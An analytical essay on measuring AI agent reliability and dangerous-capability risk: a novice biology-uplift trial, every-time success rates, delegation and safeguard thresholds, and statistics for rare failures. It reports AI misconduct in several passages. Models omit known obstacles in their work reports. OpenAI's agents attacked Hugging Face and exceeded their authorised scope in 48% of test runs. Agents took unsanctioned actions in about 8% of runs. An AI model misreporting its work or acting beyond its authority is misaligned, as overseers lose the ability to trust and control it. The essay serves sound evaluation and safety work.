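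Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much language models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease.

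The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and any language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet but no language models. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The people assessing the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked.

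The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with language models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce this difference, and the trial was too small to settle much. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% and 19%. They calculate that at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

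Low completion rates weakened the planned comparisons, so Hong and colleagues ran a post-hoc analysis that pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because the interval includes 1, the models may not have helped at all, though the estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5%. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and the group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

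Participants in the trial could not make many attempts, even though they were allowed unlimited tries. Over eight weeks, the median number of attempts that a successful participant needed was three or four for cell culture and two for each of the three later tasks. At a 2% success rate, four attempts give about an 8% chance of at least one success, compared with 87% for a hundred attempts. The models also often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to spot such errors.

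It also exposes a condition that the five premises leave out. Four people built the virus with a language model's help, but five built it without one. To claim that a model raises the risk from novices, testers need to know how much more often people succeed with the model than without it, and a few successes among the model's users aren't enough to establish that.

The result applies to novices using mid-2025 models after four hours of training in how to use them. The models initially included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available in the seventh week. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. Later models, specialised tools or more skilled users might produce a larger effect. But the trial provided a fully equipped laboratory, and a real project would be harder because it would also involve setting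 one up and obtaining materials.

Skilled laboratories can partly overcome this slowness by running many attempts at once. CSIS describes a study from August 2026 in which researchers used AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. This success rate of a little over 5% is close to the share of novices who finished the core tasks in the trial. It was enough for the researchers because they could test the designs in parallel and recognise the ones that worked. CSIS notes that the project needed expert staff, specially tuned models and extensive laboratory screening. Slowness therefore protects much more against a novice with one bench than against a well-equipped institute.

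### Long chains and single opportunities

Some harmful plans require many successes in sequence. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes a ten-step plan, like the task described earlier, only about 11% of the time. If it can retry a failed step twice, its chance of success rises to 99.2% on each step and about 92% on the whole plan. If a failed step uses up scarce material or gives the plan away, the agent can't retry and its chance stays at about 11%. An attacker therefore gains more from being able to repeat the difficult steps than from a moderate improvement in skill.

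If a person can't repeat single steps but can easily restart the whole plan, the argument from repetition still holds, because 20 runs with an 11% chance of success each give about a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. The argument fails for plans that a person can try only once or twice in total.

In other cases, the harm requires more than success at the tested task. CSIS gives several examples. A model may write persuasive propaganda, but the person using it still needs an audience that trusts him. Someone who gets a good explanation of uranium enrichment still needs centrifuges. In one study, people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus when they used a leading model instead of the internet alone. But the 153-person trial found no clear gain when novices had to do the laboratory work. A single success in such tests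 removes one obstacle. How much closer that brings the harm depends on the obstacles that remain, and the effect is largest for a group that has already overcome the others.

An AI system that itself attempts a harmful act may also have only one opportunity, in which case the relevant figure is its chance of succeeding on that attempt.

### Conditions under which occasional success suffices

| Condition | Occasional success is enough if | It is not enough if |
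|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | Attempts cost little money and time, or many can run side by side | Each one takes days and scarce materials, as for a novice in a laboratory |
| Effect of a failure | The target stays open, or others will do as well | A failure alerts a monitored target and closes the route |
| Choice of target | The attacker will accept any success | The attacker needs one particular target, and the agent may have no chance against it |
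| Recognition | The attacker can cheaply tell which attempt worked | Checking a result is costly, or the user can't spot errors |
| Harm from one success | The measured task is the last obstacle, or the attacker can repeat every step | The plan is a long chain of irreversible steps, or there is only one opportunity |
| Measured rate as a floor | The attacker's skill and budget at least match the testers', and the test resembles the real target | The attacker is weaker than the testers, or the test left out real defences |
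| Contribution of the model | People rarely or never succeed without it | People succeed about as often without it |

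## Why granting autonomy takes dependable success, and when it does not

An attacker can discard ninety-nine failed attempts and use the hundredth. When a company lets an agent work unsupervised, nobody filters out the failures, so they reach customers, accounts and live systems along with the successes. How dependable the agent must be depends on how many steps have to go right in a row, how much damage a failure does, and whether somebody could easily catch it.

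### The every-time rate

If each attempt succeeds with chance p, independently of the others, the chance that n attempts all succeed is

p^n

The every-time rate, which evaluators write as pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at one task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the rate is p^k. The same formula gives the chance of finishing a job in which every step must go right, so an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of finishing a 20-step job.

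| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

For a 95% chance of finishing 20 steps without a mistake, the agent must get each step right about 99.74% of the time. For 100 steps, it needs about 99.95%. The maximum failure rate per step is roughly the failure rate the manager will accept for the whole job, divided by the number of steps.

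The every-time rate is the right measure when one failure ruins the whole, but it matters less when the jobs are separate. If an agent processes 20 invoices and gets each one right 95% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is again 36%, but on average 19 are right, and a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. A manager who can accept one wrong invoice in 20 has little reason to care about the 36%.

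Like the at-least-once formula, p^n gives the wrong answer when p is an average over many tasks. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 100 everyday assistant tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. They based the tasks on common types of request in a set of more than 10 million. Each model worked in up to five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task in each combination, for a total of 53,100 runs.

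OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, succeeding on 62.5% of single attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded all three times on about 24% of tasks and at least once on about 95%. Instead, it succeeded all three times on 48.8% and at least once on 75.1%, so it failed every time on about a quarter of tasks and had mixed results on only about another quarter. A manager who knew which tasks the model could do dependably could delegate those, though three successes in a row are weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

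Other tests show similar gaps. MacAgentBench has 676 tasks in 25 macOS applications. The best set-up solved 85.2% of them at least once in four attempts and 58.6% all four times, according to Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026). OpenAI reports that its newer GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet-analysis benchmark correctly in all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its single-attempt rate would be about 91% if the questions were all equally hard for the model, but 62.5% if it always succeeded on some questions and never on the rest.

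### Recovery from mistakes

The table assumes that a mistake is final. Retries help a company's agent, as they help an attacker's, but only with mistakes the agent notices.

An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of finishing the 20-step job if it never detects its failures. If it gets one retry whenever it detects a failed step, and it detects 80% of its failures, its success rate on each step rises to 98.8% and its chance of finishing the job to about 79%. If it detects all of them, the chance is about 95%. How reliably the agent finishes the job therefore depends on how well it notices its own errors, as well as on its skill at each step.

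Agents handle errors fairly well when they get an error message. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) injected faults, such as timeouts and error responses, into an agent's tools with a probability of 20%. Most models kept nearly all their accuracy by retrying or finding another way. But an agent that misreads a refund policy gets no error message, so it carries on and later steps build on the mistake.

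Retrying also doesn't help once a wrong email or payment has gone out, so the plain formula is more accurate for work that includes such steps.

### The delegation rule

How high p has to be for a single job depends on what the two outcomes are worth. Let B be the gain when the agent succeeds and C the loss when it fails and nobody notices. The average result of a job is

p × B − (1 − p) × C

Delegating pays when this is above zero, which means

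p > C / (B + C)

If a success gains 100 units of value and an unnoticed failure loses 100, an agent must succeed more than half the time to produce a net gain. If the failure loses 9,900, the agent must succeed more than 99% of the time. A 60% success rate is therefore enough for the first kind of work but far too low for the second, so no single rate counts as "dependable" for every task.

The rule compares the agent with leaving the job undone, but usually a person would do the job instead, so the agent has to beat the person. Suppose a successful job is worth 100, the person succeeds 99.5% of the time and costs 30 a job, and the agent costs 10. If a failure costs 100, the person's work is worth 69 a job on average, and the agent matches that with a success rate of 89.5%. Because it is cheaper, the agent can make about twenty times as many mistakes and still be as good a choice. If a failure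 costs 9,900, the person's work is worth only 20 a job, and the agent needs a success rate of 99.3% to match it. The savings in wages then make up for very few extra mistakes.

METR cautions against delegating work on the strength of a 50% time horizon. In its January 2026 note, it wrote that some tasks, which it described as "reliability-critical and poorly verifiable", need a success probability of 98% or more to be worth automating. Under the delegation rule, a 98% threshold applies to work where an unnoticed failure loses 49 times as much as a success gains. Plenty of ordinary work is like that, such as paying suppliers or changing a live database. A 50% horizon is the right measure only where the loss and the gain are about equal.

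The rule treats one loss of 9,900 as no worse than 99 losses of 100. That is reasonable for a large firm with many jobs, but a small firm that a single such loss would bankrupt should set the bar higher than the rule does.

### What checking changes

METR's phrase "poorly verifiable" points to the largest exception, which is work whose results can be checked. A failure causes the loss C only if nobody notices it. Suppose someone checks every result, catches every failure and discards it at no further cost. If an attempt and its check together cost 10 and a success brings in 100, an agent breaks even at a 10% success rate and is profitable above it. C no longer matters, because nobody uses a failed result. Without checks, a 98% success rate was too low for the work where C is 9,900. With them, an agent that succeeds 12% of the time is worth using on it.

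The company can also repeat the job until a result passes. At a 12% success rate, that takes about eight attempts on average and costs 83 for a gain of 100. This calculation applies Irregular's expected cost per success to ordinary work. If the check is perfect and cheap, occasional success is enough for the company, as it is for an attacker who can recognise a working exploit.

A readiness claim therefore requires dependable success only when the work can't be checked with reasonable effort. Such claims are by definition about work that no person checks, but a program can still check some of that work, for example by confirming that a list is sorted or that a set of accounts balances. Software that includes such a check may deserve trust even though the agent inside it does not.

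Checks are rarely perfect, and when failures are costly, even a low miss rate matters. Suppose again that an unnoticed failure costs 9,900 and that an attempt plus its check costs 10. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is then worth using only if the check misses fewer than about 1 in 12 failures. If the agent succeeds 20% of the time, the check must miss fewer than about 1 in 800. A weaker agent needs a better check because there are more failures to catch and fewer successes to offset the missed ones. Checking can therefore make an undependable agent worth using, but only if the check is dependable.

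Having another model do the checking is cheap. Koc and colleagues graded 90 of their tasks this way, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge, and compared a sample of its verdicts on single requirements with human annotators' verdicts. The two agreed on 89.9% of 278 decisions. Of the 76 requirements that the annotators marked as failed, the judge passed 12, or about 16%. In the example above, even the agent with a 90% success rate would lose money if the check missed 16% of failures. The comparison is loose, since a bad piece of work often fails several requirements, which gives the judge several chances to reject it. But when the researchers had the judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, 6 received both a pass and a fail.

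### The price of a human check

A person may judge better than a model but costs more, and for some work checking takes about as long as doing the job. A ShellBench task shows why checking can take so long. The agent had to pick one restaurant that all the guests could reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing showed one restaurant as open, but an email showed that it was closed that evening for a private party. The agent chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed, and 331 failed solely because the answer didn't name the files that settled the budget and timing.

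The agent succeeded 98% of the time by one standard and 29% by a stricter one that required file names. A person would need those names to check the answer quickly. Without them, they would have to go back through the emails and listings, which is most of the original job.

Programmers often rely on automated tests and then read the changes before accepting them. Rabanser and colleagues credit this kind of review with the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability, since a bad suggestion does no harm if the programmer rejects it. They also note that agents tend to use similar kinds of action from one run to the next but in a varying order, which makes code review harder and changes harder to reverse, even when the final code is correct.

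Better agents may not reduce the work of review in proportion. METR expects that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more human labour. For example, 20 interventions of 15 minutes each would take five hours, while 10 interventions of 40 minutes each would take nearly seven. METR therefore argues that estimating research speed-up from time horizons requires measuring how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves.

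The easiest check is to read the agent's own account of what it did, but this works only if the account is complete. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with the two models, as finding that they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra was. A busy manager probably won't look for an obstacle that the report leaves out. Under the delegation rule, the omission turns a failure that someone would have caught into one that incurs C.

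### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

If unsupervised work depends on more than the average success rate, it matters whether the other qualities improve along with it. Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure this. They borrowed the practice of treating reliability as several separate properties from engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car-making, and chose four properties for AI agents, with twelve measures in total.

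- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with tool failures, changes in data formats and rewordings of the request.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety, in a narrow sense, is whether it keeps to its constraints, and how severe the consequences are when it doesn't.

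They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, with the agent issuing refunds and changing bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. They ran every task five times, tried five rewordings of each, injected the tool faults described above, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were.

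Accuracy rose a great deal over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low across all the models, so agents that could solve a task often failed when they repeated it. Models handled broken tools well but varied widely in how much rewording the task hurt their performance. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rate, improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's models. Agents did not get reliably better at telling their own successes from their failures, and on GAIA some of the newest models were worse at it than older ones.

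These results support the view that a higher benchmark score is a poor guide to readiness, but the way the overall reliability score is built also makes slow progress likely. Most models were already near the maximum for tolerating tool faults and format changes, so those measures had little room to rise. An agent can also score high on consistency by failing steadily. Consistency on each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate, so an agent that fails all five attempts scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds three times in five scores 0.04. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it most of the time therefore loses consistency. This may partly explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on this measure, though Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem.

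Consistent failure is no use to someone deciding whether to delegate, so the rate of success on every attempt is more relevant, and the results are somewhat better by that measure. Across all the set-ups in ShellBench, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on an average of 61.2% of tasks, and all three times on 28.2%. They therefore succeeded every time on about 46% of the tasks they could do at least once. For GPT-6 Astra, the share was 65%. The stronger model was also more dependable on the tasks within its reach, although about a third of them still gave mixed results.

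Google has also begun to measure dependability on easy questions. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* presents a test of 544 elementary questions, such as listing the colours of certain letters in a picture of a neon sign, and checks whether a model answers them and slight variations correctly every time. Google says that leading models made significant progress on this test over six months, but gives no figure. Progress on simple questions differs from progress on long jobs, but it suggests that developers can improve dependability when they aim at it.

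All these tests hold the user's behaviour fairly constant, but real customers vary. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulated customers with different personalities and gave a customer-support agent the same tasks with each. On one task, the agent's success rate was 50% with some personalities and 100% with others. The experiment had only 19 simulated conversations, so the gap could come down to one or two of them. Still, it illustrates a problem for readiness claims, because a success rate measured with polite, clear requests may not hold for other customers.

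Success can depend just as heavily on preparation. MacAgentBench's strongest set-up included ready-made recipes for common chores. It solved 89.4% of the tasks that matched a recipe, while a plain agent working from screenshots solved 55.9%. On tasks without a recipe, Help Net Security reports, the advantage disappeared, and most models did worse with the elaborate set-up than without it. A manager therefore can't use the 89.4% to predict how well an agent will do on work that has no recipe.

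### How a system fails

Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in how much harm their failures do. Suppose each success gains 100, and one agent succeeds in 95% of jobs. Nearly all its failures are minor and lose 10 each, but one job in a thousand ends in a disaster that loses 50,000. Its work is worth about 45 a job on average. A second agent succeeds in only 80% of jobs, but every failure is minor and loses 10, so its work is worth 78 a job. The delegation rule still holds, but C is the average loss over all kinds of failure, and rare, severe ones can account for most of it.

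Whether people can predict the failures matters too. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of jobs overall, but reports high confidence on 60% of all jobs and succeeds in 99% of those. A company could let it do the confident jobs alone and send the rest to a person. The service would then be dependable despite the agent's mediocre average. This requires the agent to distinguish its successes from its failures, an ability that Rabanser and colleagues found had not improved on GAIA.

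A task score may also miss harm done while reaching a correct result. In ShellBench, 2,589 (9.9%) of the 26,151 attempts that met every requirement for correct work still broke a safety requirement. One task, for instance, tested whether an agent used a private calendar entry to choose an appointment without disclosing the entry in its reply. More successful models were not always safer. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the fourth-highest success rate but broke a safety requirement in 20.6% of runs, compared with 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

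The 9.9% probably overstates the harm. Some of the safety requirements partly measure completeness. For example, an answer failed a requirement to keep a child's school pickup covered because it never mentioned the pickup. Human annotators also confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures in the sample they reviewed. But some failures would have cost money. On a task about reconciling freight bills, 40.3% of submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

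Actions that nobody asked for are more serious still. The UK's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. At that rate, an agent would have about an 82% chance of taking at least one unsanctioned action in 20 jobs. The rate may not carry over to ordinary work, which differs from test runs. But one severe failure may be too many, so the chance of at least one matters to the company that deploys the agent, as it does to an attacker's target.

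After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised scope. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for public use, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. OpenAI presents this large improvement on its own test as a reason to delegate with more confidence. The result also shows that such behaviour can change sharply from one model to the next, so a company can't assume that a new model with a better success rate is as restrained as its predecessor.

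Because an average can hide a severe failure, several researchers don't rely on the average alone. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from their overall score because an agent can behave well 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, scores an agent from 0 to 100 on its behaviour, the instructions and information it works with, its compliance with the relevant rules, and the owner's control over it. He combines the four scores with a geometric mean, which a low score reduces more than it would an ordinary average. A bad agent can still pass, since scores of 95, 95, 95 and 40 give about 77. He therefore adds hard blocks, such as a critical safety failure or the misuse of a tool, any of which caps the total below the level for release however high the other scores are. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai,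 which develops software for this kind of assessment, so he has an interest in companies adopting it, but the reasoning behind the blocks doesn't depend on his product.

A hard block on severe failures works only if there is enough testing to reveal them. If an agent causes a severe failure in one job in a thousand, there is a 63% chance of at least one in the first thousand jobs, but an 89% chance that a test of 122 runs would show none.

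## How sure one must be, and how much testing that takes

Even after 122 runs without a failure, a company would still be unsure how often its agent fails. It has to choose both the failure rate that matters for its decision and how confident it needs to be that the agent is above or below that rate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes a task's estimated success probability, which indicates how likely an attempt is to succeed, from the uncertainty around it, which indicates how precise the estimate is.

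Arguments about occasional success often confuse the success rate that matters with how confident one must be about it. "Two successes in a hundred are enough" is about the rate, while "restrict the model unless tests show that it can't do this" is about confidence. For the agent that succeeded in three of ten attempts, a 95% confidence interval (a range calculated so that it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time) runs from about 7% to 65%. If the safety team cares about rates above 2% and the operations team needs 99%, ten attempts are enough to settle both claims, because the whole interval lies between those thresholds. They would not be enough for a team whose threshold was 50%, which falls inside the interval.

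### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't decide from the evidence alone how much evidence is enough to accept a claim. As *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk* sets out his argument, scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job, and to accept one they must decide that its probability is high enough. That decision presupposes a value judgment, so scientists make value judgments as scientists. The judgment is about how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that people want very strong evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but will accept much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. The philosopher Carl Hempel called the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

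In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas recounts how philosophers had tried to keep values out of hypothesis testing, even if values influenced which ideas scientists thought of. In a 2000 article, she extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. Her best-known example is a study of dioxin in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumours. Anyone classifying a borderline slide risks either a false positive or a false negative. A tester deciding whether a half-working exploit counts as a success is in the same position.

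The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. They should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who have to act. The same hypothesis can matter to many decisions, and mistakes do more harm in some than in others, so no single standard of evidence could suit them all. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and so must have judged the evidence for it strong enough.

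Jeffrey's advice suits outside evaluators, who can publish the number of attempts and successes, along with the set-up, and let a developer or a government decide what to do. But evaluators still have to decide when to stop testing, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) combines the two positions. It recommends doing more runs where mistakes have greater consequences and fixing minimum acceptable results before testing starts, but it keeps the measures separate instead of merging them into one score.

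### When to raise safeguards

The cost of being wrong can be turned into a rule. Let q be the probability, given all the evidence, that a model has a dangerous capability. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, in which the developer adds safeguards to a model that didn't need them, and M the cost of a miss, in which the developer leaves them off a model that did. Adding safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F. Leaving them off has an expected cost of q × M. Adding them is therefore better when q × M is greater than (1 − q) × F, which means

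q > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should act when the hazard is more likely than not. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it should act once the hazard's probability reaches 1%. The formula has the same form as the delegation rule, but its probability is the assessors' degree of belief about the model rather than the agent's chance of completing a job.

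M is the harm that safeguards would have prevented, minus what they would have cost. Suppose safeguards cost 10 whether or not the hazard is real, and the harm without them would be 1,000. If they would prevent all of that harm, M is 990 and the threshold is 1%. If they would prevent only a tenth of it, M is 90 and the threshold is 10%, so weaker safeguards require more confidence that the hazard is real.

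The rule also determines how much testing is enough. Suppose assessors think there is a 20% chance that an agent succeeds in a tenth of its attempts at a dangerous task, and an 80% chance that it can't do the task at all. After 8 straight failures, the probability that it can do the task falls below 10%, and after 31 it falls below 1%. A developer for whom a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm could stop testing after 8 failures, while one for whom it is 99 times as bad would need 31.

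In practice, nobody knows M for a rare catastrophe to within a factor of ten, and a tenfold change in M changes the threshold by nearly a factor of ten. The rule is most useful for finding where people disagree. Two people who agree that the probability is 3% may still disagree about safeguards because they disagree about the costs.

A developer bears most of the losses from a false alarm, through lost sales and delay, while the public bears most of the harm from a miss. Suppose F is 10 and M is 990, and the developer bears all of F but only 10 of M. If it weighed only its own losses, it would wait to act until the hazard was 50% likely, whereas the threshold that counts everyone's losses is 1%. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, argue that competition between developers can also prevent them from building good tests or acting on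 the results.

### What false alarms cost

With a large enough M, the rule would recommend safeguards for nearly every model, so it matters that F isn't small.

The most obvious drawback is that people lose benefits. A filter that wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand blocks 10,000 of every ten million harmless requests, some of them from doctors, students and laboratory workers with ordinary reasons to ask. A delayed release withholds the whole model from everyone. These losses are easier to overlook than a single disaster because they are spread thinly over many people.

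In cybersecurity, restrictions also deny tools to defenders, who use the same skills as attackers to find flaws. Some of this harm occurs only when the alarm is correct, because a model that can't find flaws wouldn't have helped defenders anyway. That part reduces M. But a model can help defenders without being dangerous enough to meet a threshold. If it reliably finds flaws but can't exploit them, restricting it on the suspicion that it can write exploits is a false alarm that leaves defenders with more unpatched flaws. Giving known defenders access while restricting everyone else lowers F, so the developer can act on weaker evidence.

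A long series of false alarms may also lead people to ignore later warnings, including one about a model that really is dangerous. A developer that acts on a 1% probability should expect about 99 in 100 of its alarms at that level to be false, even if its probabilities are accurate. If it follows Jeffrey's advice and publishes "we think there is a 1% chance, and a miss would be very bad", the absence of any harm afterwards doesn't show that it was wrong.

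### Proving presence and proving absence

One genuine success proves that an agent can sometimes do a task, but it is weak evidence of how often. After one success in ten attempts, the true rate could be as low as 0.5% at 95% confidence, or 200 attempts per success. With two successes in ten, the lowest plausible rate is about 3.7%, or 27 attempts per success. A few more successes therefore make it much easier for an assessor to estimate how many attempts an attack would take.

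Failures are much weaker evidence. Testers can reject any success rate p at which the chance of n straight failures, (1 − p)^n, is below 5%, so the highest rate still possible at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The same formula can put an upper limit on the failure rate after an unbroken run of successes. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on the reliability of agents trained by trial and error, uses it to calculate that about 45 episodes without a failure show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. Raising the confidence to 95% takes 59 episodes.

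| Attempts, all with the same result | If all failed, the true success rate could be as high as | If all succeeded, the true success rate could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

An agent that fails ten times in a row could still have a success rate of about one in four. Even after 200 failures in a row, the rate could be 1.5%. Irregular paid $3.81 an attempt on its cryptography challenge, and at that price each success would cost about $250.

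A useful claim of absence has to cover as many attempts as an attacker could make. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 10% chance of succeeding even once, testers would need to see about 2,840 attempts fail in a row. At these levels of confidence and risk, testers need about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker, which is rarely practical when each attempt takes hours.

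### What a clean record covers

These figures apply only to the set-up that the testers used. In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) recommends that evaluators start with basic elicitation, then look at the remaining failures and treat them differently depending on whether more work would probably fix them. If an agent fails 200 times, the failures are evidence about its ability when it didn't understand the problem, but about the tool when it couldn't parse the tool's output.

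Even a well-run test can miss the capability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three ways: the tests may leave out relevant abilities, cover too narrow a range of conditions, or examine components separately when the dangerous behaviour comes from combining them. Repeating the same tasks wouldn't fix any of these problems.

A model's ability can also improve after the test. To deal with this, *When does capability elicitation bound risk* describes testing a fixed version that is, if anything, more capable than the current deployment, then repeating the tests as scaffolds and training methods advance. This works only if the model stays secure on the developer's servers, because the developer can't retest or withdraw a stolen copy. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends a large margin between what the model can do and what would be dangerous. It warns that arguments based on this margin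 will get weaker, since a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

In Bova and colleagues' mathematical model, the estimate of a system's danger is the most severe level that any test has detected, so it can be lower than the true level but not higher. When testing is too sparse, the estimate falls further behind the true level, and developers notice later that a model has crossed a threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between tests for more severe dangers and tests close to the most advanced ability already detected, so that a sudden jump doesn't go unnoticed for long.

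### Estimating very low success rates

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used two methods to try to estimate low success rates without thousands of complete attempts. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests both.

The milestone method divides a task into steps that the agent must complete in order. Testers start the agent at each step as if it had already completed the earlier ones, measure its success rate there and multiply the rates. If an agent has a 10% chance at each of four steps, testers would need about 10,000 attempts at the whole task to see one success, but 50 attempts at each step, or 200 in total, would produce about five successes per step.

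When an agent can't get past a step, the testers use the expert best-of-N method. They sample several possible next actions from the model and sort them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert then picks the first one that looks likely to make progress. If it is number i in the list, the estimated chance that the model would choose it unaided is 1 / (i × (i + 1)), or 1/2 for the first option and 1/12 for the third. Multiplying these chances over all the choices gives an estimate of the model's chance of completing the whole task.

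Højmark and colleagues tried both methods on ten tasks, mostly from the GAIA benchmark, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They made 100 complete attempts at each task and 100 tries at each milestone. When a complete attempt counted as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the milestone method worked well, and the true success rate fell outside its 97.5% interval for only one task. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the method consistently underestimated the agents' success rates. This was because agents had found ways to the answer that skipped or reordered the milestones, as someone planning an attack also might.

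The expert method did worse. Its estimates were too low for every task and had little relation to the real success rates, partly because it never gives a step more than a 1/2 chance, however easy the step is. A task with ten trivial steps would get an estimate of about 1 in 1,000 even if the agent always completed it.

Both errors make a model look safer than it is. But the experiment couldn't check the methods at the very low rates DeepMind proposed them for, because 100 attempts can't measure a rate of 1 in 10,000. Højmark and colleagues recommended using methods from rare-event simulation, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate how likely rare failures are.

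Later researchers have taken up similar ideas, though mostly for single responses from chat models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each test query is to produce a harmful response, even if it usually produces a refusal. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so they fit a line to the top ten and extend it. Using 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse forecasts. When they forecast the most dangerous query, they underestimated how dangerous it was 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The forecasts assume that real queries resemble the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. These assumptions are the weakest point in a claim about determined attackers.

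Two newer methods make the rare event more common, then adjust the estimate to compensate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, samples harmful responses from it, and weights them by how likely the original model was to produce them. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a series of increasingly severe behaviours and multiply the chances of getting from each level to the next, much as the milestone method does. They needed as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. They studied excessively long and repetitive responses to artificially generated prompts, and they caution that their probabilities don't estimate how often these behaviours occur in ordinary use.

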